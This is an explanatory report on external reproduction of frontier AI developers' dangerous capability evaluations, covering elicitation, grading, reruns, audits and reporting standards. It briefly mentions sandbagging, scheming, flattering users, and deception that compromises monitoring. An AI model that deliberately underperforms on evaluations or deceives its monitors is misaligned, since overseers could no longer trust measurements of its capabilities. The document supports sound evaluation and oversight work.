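# External reproduction of AI developers' dangerous capability evaluations

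## What dangerous capability evaluations are and who repeats them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish the results in a model report, which most of them call a system card or model card. Whether anyone outside the company can repeat a test and get the same result is a separate, largely practical question.

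*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes four main kinds of test. Question sets are written problems for the model, with answers marked automatically. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task on a computer, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find a string hidden in a target system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help or forbidden answers from the model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Question sets and agent tasks run on software, so an outsider may be able to repeat them. Red teamers usually try each scenario only once, and repeating an uplift study requires new participants.

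### From a score to a claim about risk

A test score is hard to interpret without a threshold to compare it to. Several large developers have published safety frameworks in which they name, in advance, capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A typical example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards or make a second assessment of the remaining risk.

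*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sets out three common ways of arguing that a model falls short of such a threshold. A comparison takes the fewest resources. The developer shows that the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model it already judged safe to release. This argument holds only if the earlier judgement was sound and both models were tested under the same conditions. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help attackers past what stops them now. If experts think that novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model can supply that skill. The argument is only as good as the experts' choice of bottleneck. A threat simulation doesn't depend on that choice. Novices carry out a harmless stand-in for a core part of the attack, some with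 the model and some without, and the developer measures the difference in their success.

One convincing demonstration can show that a model has a capability, but to show that a model lacks one, the developer must give some reason to think that nobody else could get more out of the model than the developer's own testers did. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its own methods fall far short of what a well-motivated actor could achieve. It also warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, since they do not mirror how people really use a model. A low score on a question set is therefore only part of the argument that a model is below a capability threshold, though it is often the part expressed as a number.

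### One test from start to finish

A hypothetical developer has 240 open-ended questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Virologists wrote the questions, and the company has kept them off the internet. Ten experts averaged 50% on them. Before testing a model, the developer decides that a score under 50% will count as evidence that the model is below the company's biological threshold.

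The testers first choose a version of the model. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the public usually gets a late one that the company has trained to refuse harmful requests and surrounded with filters. Many testers prefer a helpful-only model, one without the training to refuse, because a refusal hides what the model could have answered. In December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours 18 minutes, for about $50 of computation, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI answered that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had tighter safeguards. Both statements can be true, because they describe different systems. To repeat a test, an outsider needs access to the same checkpoint, with the same safeguards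 on or off.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools, fine-tuning and compute to get the model's best performance. They try different instructions and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. They may also put the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. Elicitation can inflate the score if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later count. Our developer avoids this by tuning on 40 questions and testing on 200 others. To repeat this step, an outsider needs the final prompts, settings and scaffold, and ideally some idea of how much effort went into finding them.

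The testers then run the 200 questions five times each and collect 1,000 answers. For each answer, the software stores a transcript, the full record of what the model received and produced in that run. To repeat the test, outsiders need computing power and, above all, the questions, which can be hard to get. For example, DualChem is a real set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI made with the US government's testing centre. Experts curated the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy explains that the makers held the data back so that no model would have seen it before. Models learn from tests that circulate widely, so publishing the questions would help outsiders repeat the test but also spoil it.

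A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides which of the 1,000 answers are correct. Open-ended answers are hard to grade well. The AI Security Institute has domain experts write a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain, then gives it to a language model to grade with. It revises the grading instructions over several rounds and compares the model's grades with those of human experts. To reproduce the grades, an outsider needs the rubric, the grading model, its instructions and some of the human grades for comparison.

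Say the grader passes 430 of 1,000 answers, and another 120 are refusals. If the developer counts refusals as wrong, the score is 43%. If it leaves them out, the score is 430 out of 880, or 49%. The Frontier Model Forum lists refusals among the things to rule out before reading a low score as a lack of ability, along with "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. The difference between the two scores comes from the scoring rule, which an outsider with the transcripts could apply again without running the model.

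Last, the developer infers a level of risk. The model scored 43%, seven points under the 50% line, so the company reports it as below threshold. If refusals were left out and a slightly more generous grader passed a dozen more answers, the score would be just over 50%, and the pre-set rule would no longer support the claim, even though nobody had cheated. To judge the inference, a reader needs the threshold, the reasoning that connects these questions to a real attack, and the details of the human baseline: whether the ten experts had internet access, how long they had, and whether anyone gave them a reason to try hard.

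### Why outsiders want to check

The developer has a financial stake in the result. A result above the threshold can lead to more safeguards or a later release, and the people who make the many small choices described above work for the company that bears the cost. This can bias their choices even if they act in good faith. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for inviting outside testers. UK AISI puts more emphasis on public confidence, saying that an independent tester removes real or perceived conflicts of interest.

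Rushed evaluations are another worry, although the strongest testimony about them concerns outside evaluators rather than developers. The AI Security Institute says that delivering rigorous evaluations on tight timelines before a release is a key challenge. By its estimates, a light round of automated tests takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting, while full expert red teaming can take several weeks. It tries to save time by writing and reviewing its methods, and even the outline of its report, before the model arrives. A developer's own staff work towards the same release date, so they probably feel some of the same pressure.

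The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that outsiders who re-run a test tend to find implementation errors in the original, scores that shift with small changes in a prompt, biases in the scoring method, and effects of settings such as temperature that the first team did not notice. The Forum describes these problems in general terms, without tying them to particular models or companies, but it represents the developers and so has little reason to exaggerate them.

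People inside and outside the companies also base decisions on the results. After the GPT-6.2 Astra test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and urged organisations to disconnect any system that did not need the internet, TRT Haber reported. Results do not always affect decisions so directly. In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a contest among presidential advisers in which the government's own technical tests seem to have had little influence.

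### Who does the checking

Six organisations come up again and again. Three are public bodies:

- **UK AISI** is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, according to the AI Security Institute itself. It has tested models since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 the government renamed it CAISSI. Its tasks, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
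- **The EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is the only one of the six with a statutory power to demand access to a model.

The other three are private. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own. SecureBio, also an American nonprofit, works on biological risk and developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a question set that OpenAI has used to assess its models. Apollo Research, a British firm, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

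Private testers see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. OpenAI, for example, has given testers early checkpoints and, where the test called for it, versions with fewer safeguards. In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all of them payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. Outside testing of unreleased models probably requires some agreement like this, but a tester who wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

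Even a public body such as UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation, because it cannot compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it first, although American testers had access. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration dropped the request after 17 days. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the reversal only allowed American developers to share their models early if they wished.

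CAISI has no power to compel developers either, and it has less money than UK AISI. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. That excludes a further £120 million that the British government promised in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI's independence is in some doubt. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments, according to Transformer, although NIST's page lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, in a story that América TeVé carried as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

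These organisations often test a model with their own tasks and methods, which is useful but does not check the developer's result. Checking that result requires someone to run the developer's test again. The question is whether someone else can repeat the test if the developer documents it in a standard form. A good document can include the prompts, settings, rubric and scoring rule, but it cannot supply the checkpoint or computing power, and there are sound reasons to leave out the test questions. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, down to the exact prompts, which it says is "often difficult to achieve".

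## Kinds of outside check and what each can establish

An outsider can check a developer's result in five ways, one of which the Frontier Model Forum calls replication testing. The five differ in what the developer hands over and in who runs the model. The hypothetical virology test, with its 200 questions, 1,000 answers and score of 43%, can illustrate all five.

### Five checks on one result

In a re-analysis, the outsider recomputes the result from the developer's existing logs or data, without running the tested model again. An outsider with the 1,000 transcripts can recount the passes, apply the rubric to a sample of answers and reconsider how to treat the 120 refusals. Regrading the old answers with a different grading model is still re-analysis, because the tested model produces no new answers.

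In a rerun, the outsider repeats the developer's own test with the same tasks, settings and model version, and compares the results. Here the outsider would ask the same checkpoint the same 200 questions five times each and collect 1,000 new answers. Few of these would match the old answers word for word, so the outsider would compare scores.

A spot-check does either of these on a smaller scale. The outsider might rerun 20 questions, read 50 transcripts or regrade 100 answers. It matters a great deal who picks the sample, because a developer can pick questions it knows will come out as reported.

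Some developers will not give outsiders their questions, agent software or unreleased model. They can instead offer a witnessed run, in which the developer runs the test while an outsider watches. A careful witness would choose the questions on the day, ask for proof of which checkpoint is loaded and take away a copy of the transcripts. But the test runs on the developer's equipment, so the witness still has to trust much of what appears on the screen.

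In an independent test, the outsider measures the same capability with its own tasks and methods. An institute might write 150 virology questions, build its own scaffold and get a score of 61%. The result would be useful, but it would not show that the developer's 43% was wrong.

### Reproducible, replicable and reproduced

Scientists have names for most of these activities, but different fields use them in contradictory ways. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) offers two definitions meant to work across disciplines. A result is reproducible if a second researcher gets consistent results using the original data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It is replicable if separate studies of the same question, each with its own data, reach consistent results.

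The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other fields, as announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result using the authors' own artifacts, such as their code and data. "Results Replicated" means that a different team got it using artifacts it had developed completely independently. ACM did not change badges already awarded, so a "Replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "Reproduced" badge means today.

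The appendix on model evaluations in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluations to be reproducible and internally and externally valid. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent evaluation results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. These rules apply only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

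The EU wording is close to that of the National Academies, but the two may classify a rerun differently, depending on what counts as the data. If the data are the 200 questions, a rerun uses the same data and is a reproduction. If the data are the 1,000 answers, a rerun collects new data and is a replication, and only a re-analysis is a reproduction. The National Academies lean towards the second reading, since they equate reproducibility with recomputation and treat a study that follows the original methods but gathers new data as a replication. Under the ACM terms, a rerun is a reproduction because the outsider uses the developer's artifacts. It is probably also a reproduction under the EU definition. An independent test is a replication for both the Academies and the ACM. Neither word fits a witnessed run well, and the nearest term is "repeatability", which ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*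 reserves for researchers who can reliably repeat their own result.

A second ambiguity, which matters more in practice, is that "reproducible" can mean either that somebody could repeat the work or that somebody has. The National Academies distinguish between whether a study presents its data and analysis clearly enough to be checked and whether its result holds up when checked. The EU definition uses the first sense, and the European Commission lists several ways to meet it. These include a successful reproduction by an independent third party, secure release of adequate amounts of the evaluation data, code and documentation to the AI Office, or the use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools. A developer could therefore meet the reproducibility requirement before anyone outside had repeated any of its tests.

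### Which faults each check can find

A published result can mislead in at least five ways. Someone may have graded or added up the answers wrongly. The developer may have reported only its more convenient runs. The testers may have elicited too little from the model, or the task may not measure the dangerous capability. The score may also be sound but not support the conclusion about risk. The table adds a sixth row for reviewers who only read the developer's documents, because none of the five checks deals well with that last fault.

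| Check | Arithmetic or grading error | Selective reporting | Weak elicitation | Invalid task | Unsound step from score to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Yes, with transcripts and rubric | Only if the logs are complete | Partly: refusals and broken tools are visible | Partly, if the outsider reads the tasks | No |
| Rerun | Arithmetic, yes; a biased grader, no | Lucky runs, but not unreported tests | No | No | No |
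| Spot-check | Yes, within the sample | Partly, if the outsider picks the sample | Partly, from sampled transcripts | Partly, from sampled tasks | No |
| Witnessed run | Errors in the run watched | Weakly | No | No | No |
| Independent test | No | Only as a hint | Yes, if the outsider gets more out of the model | Yes, if better tasks change the answer | Partly, by adding evidence |
| Document review | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Yes |

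The rerun row in the table is weak because a rerun can miss faults in the original evaluation. If the grading model marks unusual but correct answers wrong, it will do the same in the rerun, and the score will again be near 43%. To find the fault, somebody has to grade answers by hand, which the outsider could have done with the old transcripts. A rerun can also miss selective reporting. If the developer tested four checkpoints and published only the lowest score, a rerun on that checkpoint would confirm the score, and only a full list of runs would reveal the other three.

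An outsider who gets a much higher score by fair means has shown that the developer's testers did not elicit everything the model can do, but a matching score shows little, since both teams may have missed the same technique. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, treat adequate elicitation as one of the core assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it failed a test. They think developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, provided that evaluators get more access than the public does, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training. They see no clear way to justify it for harm that a model might cause on its own, because evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do.

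They also count a task as valid only if a model that fails it must also fail at the dangerous activity it represents. Otherwise, a low score does not support a claim of safety. If an attacker could get around the laboratory problems in the virology questions, for instance by hiring a technician, a model that answers them badly might still help with the attack. Rerunning the test would not reveal this. The Frontier Model Forum assigns this problem to "methodology review", in which experts examine a test's design without running it. They might ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, or whether a biology test is about making weapons or about microbiology in general.

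The Forum describes a "holistic review" of the developer's whole argument, which covers the step from score to risk. Reviewers look for flaws such as circular reasoning, or treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger is absent. The main weakness of document review is that documents describe what the developer meant to do. The Forum accepts that reviewers who don't run the evaluation cannot catch implementation errors, which a rerun is good at finding.

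The argument can also fail because the score applies to only one of a company's many systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a company typically has several checkpoints, internal research models and versions tuned for particular customers, and that a new tool or a looser filter can change what any of them will do. An accurate finding about the flagship product may therefore mislead anyone who applies it to the whole company.

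### Hard cases

Suppose a government institute runs a model on its own cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent tries to break into. The developer has already tested the same model on a range it built itself. The institute's work is an independent test of the same question, whether the model can carry out a cyberattack, even if the checkpoint is identical. If the model succeeds in three attempts out of ten on the developer's range and eight out of ten on the institute's, neither result refutes the other, because one network may be better defended or one team may have allowed the agent more time. The two sides can sensibly compare only their conclusions, such as whether the model exceeds the developer's threshold.

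The classification changes if the institute lends its range to the developer. If the developer runs that range and publishes a score, and the institute then runs it again on the same version with the same settings, the institute is doing a rerun, even though it supplied the tasks. A check is a rerun if the outsider follows the procedure behind the published score. An outsider who starts with the developer's test but improves the prompts is no longer doing a rerun. A higher score would then be evidence of weak elicitation, but it would not show whether the developer had reported its own result correctly.

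Using a test written by outsiders can also be mistaken for an outside check. When OpenAI runs SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test on its own models, nobody outside OpenAI has checked the result. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate category, "supplementation", for outside experts who add to a developer's own testing in this way.

Outside checks also vary in how independent they are. UK AISI wrote its evaluation software, Inspect, for its own use and for the wider field. If a developer and an outside tester both build on Inspect, a bug in it could distort both results in the same direction, making their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The ACM standard of completely independent artifacts would exclude such a pair. That standard is probably too strict in practice, but the shared software is worth declaring.

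In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of an exercise in which each company ran its own in-house tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. Each company independently tested a rival's product. Neither replicated the other's published results, because neither ran the other's tests on the other's models. Most of the tests also concerned the models' behaviour, such as whether they flatter users or give in to attempts to get round their safety training, rather than dangerous capabilities.

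The exercise also raises a question about what counts as an independent tester. The European Commission defines an independent external party, roughly, as one that does not depend on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A direct competitor could easily meet that definition, yet it gains if the other company's model looks bad. It is also likely to know its own models better than its rival's, and so to elicit less capability from the rival's. To rerun each other's evaluations, the companies would have had to exchange their test software and questions, which are much more sensitive than access to a public model.

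### Should outsiders spend their time on reruns?

There is a reasonable case that outsiders should not rerun a developer's tests, because access to an unreleased model is scarce and a rerun shows, at best, that the developer's work is repeatable. This case assumes that a rerun repeats the flaws of the original test, that developers rarely misreport their results, and that time with the model is short.

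The first premise is true. The National Academies illustrate it with an archery target on which three arrows sit close together but far from the bullseye, so the shooting is precise but inaccurate. Similarly, if the virology questions are invalid, ten reruns that all score 43% would agree with each other and still not measure what they are meant to measure. New questions from a different team could produce a different score, and if they produced a similar one, the agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement among reruns. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks that confidence grows when several parties reach similar conclusions by different methods.

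If an institute's own test gives a different score from the developer's, the gap alone doesn't show the cause. Suppose the developer reports 43% and the institute gets 61%. The institute used different questions, a different scaffold and a different grader, and it may have received a different checkpoint without knowing it. Rerunning the developer's test with the same method helps separate these causes. If the rerun gives 44%, the developer's number was sound and the difference lies in the methods. The institute can then change one part at a time. Switching to its own scaffold might raise the score to 54%, then its grader to 57% and its questions to 61%, although the size of each step could depend on the order. If the rerun gives 58% instead, something is wrong with the version, the documentation or the original report.

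An outsider without the developer's test can make a rougher check, which takes no time with the new model, by comparing an older public model's scores under both methods. Suppose the older model scored 30% on the developer's questions and scores 48% on the institute's. The gap is again 18 points, which suggests that the institute's method simply produces higher scores. However, this assumes that the change of method helps both models equally, and a stronger model may well make better use of a good scaffold. The AI Security Institute already tests public systems to get baselines and asks developers for their internal results to calibrate its own, so this comparison seems feasible.

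The second premise, that misreporting is rare, is harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. If few people have examined the work behind the published results, a short list of known misreports is weak evidence that misreporting is rare. The premise also conflates dishonesty with error. The Frontier Model Forum lists faulty implementations and unnoticed scoring biases as problems that replication finds, and honest teams often produce both.

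Misreporting may also be rare partly because somebody might check. A company that knows nobody will ever rerun its tests loses nothing by publishing the more reassuring of two scores. Suppose outsiders rerun one result in ten, chosen after publication, and catch four out of five of the false ones they rerun. A false result then has an 8% chance of being exposed. A company that cares only about its own gain would be deterred if it stood to lose more than 12.5 times what it gained by misreporting. A large developer could easily lose that much, but only if the tester is free to publish. Where the developer approves what testers say, as OpenAI does, the loss could be close to zero.

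The third premise is right that time is short but wrong about what takes it up. The European Commission regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A rerun can use more of that period than its computing time suggests. UK AISI can start its own prepared tests at once, but it has to install, understand and debug somebody else's software first. A developer could reduce this delay by handing over the software early and letting the outsider practise on an older model. A re-analysis needs no time with the model and could wait until after release. A spot-check of 20 questions might take an afternoon.

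There is therefore a strong case against repeating a whole set of tests, but a weak one against rerunning a few results that the outsider chooses, and a weaker one still against re-analysis. Outsiders should spend most of their limited time on independent tests, because the faults most likely to hide a dangerous capability are weak elicitation and invalid tasks, and a rerun finds neither. But if nobody reruns anything, outsiders will have no good way to explain a disagreement between their results and the developer's.

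### What the developers' forum and the auditors propose

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work similarly. It says assessors might rerun everything when the risks are high and resources allow, but more often they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. For models far from any threshold, targeted confirmation may be enough. For models near or past one, developers might combine it with tests that outsiders design. The Forum also lists obstacles to a full rerun: cost, techniques or infrastructure that a company cannot safely share, and natural variation in a model's answers.

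At least part of the sample of results that outsiders check should be random, even though small errors matter most close to a threshold. With a 50% threshold, the most harmful misreport would turn a true score of 55% into a reported 30%, and an outsider who checked only reported scores near the threshold would miss it. The Forum also leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments to the developers. This weakens deterrence further, because a company has little to fear from checks if it chooses which of its results are checked.

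Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show people who rely on audit results, such as customers, insurers and governments, how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes all the access of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Technical work | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | The auditors' own private tests; limited red teaming | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
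| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal values; samples of logs; internal safety documents; staff interviews | Reruns of a sample of the developer's tests; extensive red teaming; checks for sandbagging | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the internals of all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; study of the models' internal workings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
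| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | Verification of hardware and records, with several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The scale puts independent tests first and reruns second. This fits the view that an outsider's limited time should go first to independent tests, but much of the reason is practical. An outsider can run private tests through an ordinary connection to the model, while a rerun requires access to the developer's records. The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though it calls these figures very uncertain. It recommends that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading companies aim for AAL-2 soon. Its forecast in January 2026 was that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle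 of that year and that the two highest levels might follow in 2027, given enough investment. Some of its authors work for organisations that could expect to carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, though the paper is open about what each level would miss.

At AAL-2, auditors can detect sloppy practice and the cherry-picking of favourable results, which nobody can do reliably at AAL-1. They still have to assume that their sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The paper's template conclusion for this level begins "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", but the auditors reproduce only a sample of those evaluations, so an auditor who used that sentence would be claiming too much. An AAL-1 audit involves no reruns, so a company could pass one without anyone outside having checked the scores in its model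 report.

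## What standard documentation tells an outsider

Most readers of a model report never see the developer's transcripts or question files, so they can check only what the developer chose to write down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common list of what developers should write down. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and it borrows the idea of a reporting checklist from medicine and machine learning. Its eight authors, who include staff of METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society before releasing the first version in August 2025.

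That version covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, for chemical and biological (ChemBio) capabilities. Its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks but don't consider it sufficient for red teaming or uplift studies. It deals only with the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a "highly flawed" test, as long as the report gives reviewers enough information to notice the flaws.

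### The criteria and how assessors score them

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A single test rarely has to meet all of them, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, and a developer without a human baseline answers a different set of questions. The last column of the table roughly sorts the criteria by use.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports | Mainly useful for |
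|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and type of attacker in question; scores that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer | Interpreting |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions; who wrote the rubric; who or what graded the answers, how, and with what agreement | Interpreting and rerunning |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools, scaffold, settings and limits | Rerunning |
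| Model performance | 3 | Mean or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | Interpreting, comparing a rerun, a little re-analysis |
| Baseline | 5 | Number, qualifications, scores and working conditions of human experts, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison | Interpreting |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what would have changed it; a forecast; time allowed for review; disagreements | Interpreting |

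Assessors give a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for partial satisfaction and nothing otherwise. Each criterion has a minimum, which a report must meet in full to get half credit, and usually a further requirement for full credit. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report that gives only the interval gets half a point, while one that gives only the number of runs gets nothing. McCaslin and colleagues do not think a report gives outsiders enough for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

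Information published outside the report earns no points, even if it appears in the benchmark's original paper. However, a developer may leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as UK AISI, and includes a statement from that party in the report. The independent party will then have reviewed some documents, but not necessarily run any evaluations.

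Assessors check whether information is present, so a report can score well even if its details conflict. For example, two of the standard's sample entries give a fictional model the same mean score of 47.3% with the same confidence interval, but one bases it on ten runs and the other on five. If this happened in a report on a real test, a team planning to rerun it would have to ask which number of runs was correct.

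### From interpreting a score to repeating it

Most of the criteria help a reader interpret a score. For example, knowing that ten virologists with internet access averaged 50% helps a reader judge a model's score of 43%. Someone rerunning the test wouldn't need the virologists' scores, since the model would receive the same questions either way.

STREAM helps least with re-analysis, because none of its 28 criteria calls for transcripts or question-by-question scores. The criteria do include disclosing how far refusals affected the test, so a reader of a good report could recompute the virology score without the refusals, but could not check the grading. Developers already have the transcripts and scores, but these are probably left out of STREAM because it describes a public document, and transcripts about dangerous biology do not belong in one. A developer could still follow STREAM while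 giving the transcripts to UK AISI and publishing the institute's recount.

About ten of the 28 criteria bear directly on rerunning a test. McCaslin and colleagues say that the test construction and elicitation groups include details outsiders need to reproduce results "in similar settings". A developer with full marks in both has named the model version, the safeguards, the tools, the temperature, the limits on computing and the grading model, but it may not have published the exact text that the models received. For full credit on grading, it must provide one example of the grader's prompt, which it may redact. For full credit on elicitation, it must describe how the testers designed their prompts, with examples if possible. This is enough for a reader to understand the test, but a team trying to reproduce the score needs the exact prompts, because small changes in them can shift it.

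The authors accept part of this in a footnote, where they write that even a highly detailed report may not let outsiders replicate every result, because the result may depend on private model versions, scaffolds or tests. Elsewhere they describe each criterion as necessary for outsiders to "understand, scrutinize, and replicate" an evaluation. The two statements are compatible, since meeting the necessary criteria may not be sufficient for replication, but a developer could easily quote only the second and present full marks as proof that its results are replicable.

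### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and all three came out before STREAM, so the companies had not written them to meet it. For most of the tests, two analysts applied the criteria separately and recorded their reasons, though Gemini's report had only one analyst at this stage. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. The authors had all worked on STREAM, so they knew the criteria well, but people without that background may not score the reports the same way. They acknowledge that reasonable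 observers could disagree with some of their judgements.

The scores were low. The o3 report met, at least partly, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report's best score on any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. But the companies had different gaps, so each could have improved a good deal by copying the others. Of the 23 criteria in the study's overall count, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully.

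No report even partly met any of the remaining seven criteria. These included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Only the missing elicitation details would stop a rerun. A sample question would have helped readers judge the 33 private questions on bioweapons in the Claude report, but a rerun needs all 33. A statement of which results would have changed the conclusion guards against the developer changing its standard after seeing the results, but does not affect whether a rerun gives the same score.

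A report can omit information that helps readers interpret its results but that an outsider doesn't need to rerun its tests. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three, although on one test the experts had faced a harder version. This comparison makes the results look considerably more serious.

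The format of a test can greatly change the result of a rerun. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct option. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct option, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI named the format it used, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differs slightly from the final one. An outsider who ran o3 on the published test according to SecureBio's instructions would have got a score 15 points below OpenAI's, even if neither had made a mistake.

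A STREAM score is a poor guide to whether an outsider can rerun a test. The Gemini report scored 5 out of 19 for its documentation of tests including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions. The makers of that test have published the questions, so an outsider could at least download them and begin. A developer could also get full marks for documenting a private test that nobody outside the company can run.

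The three reports also provide little evidence about reports from late 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and they urged others to repeat the exercise on newer models.

### What other formats add

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides broader and more recent evidence on missing settings. It introduces a public database of about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models, with software that flags what each record lacks. It separates whether the documentation lets a reader understand a score from whether somebody could run the test again. To assess whether a test could be rerun, the software checks only for the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agent tests, it also checks for the software that ran the test, the plan and the limits on the agent.

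Even so, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these items. For agent tests, which include many cyber evaluations, no record contained the plan or the limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. In these cases, the developers' records contained on average 0.0% of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records 16.6%.

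These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. The database draws on testing software, leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, so it may miss a temperature setting that a company reports deep in a PDF. It also covers all kinds of benchmarks, so its averages may not hold for dangerous capability evaluations. A record that passes the check can still lack much of what an outsider needs to rerun an evaluation. The check leaves out random seeds and hardware, and it does not cover whether an outsider can get access to the model or the questions.

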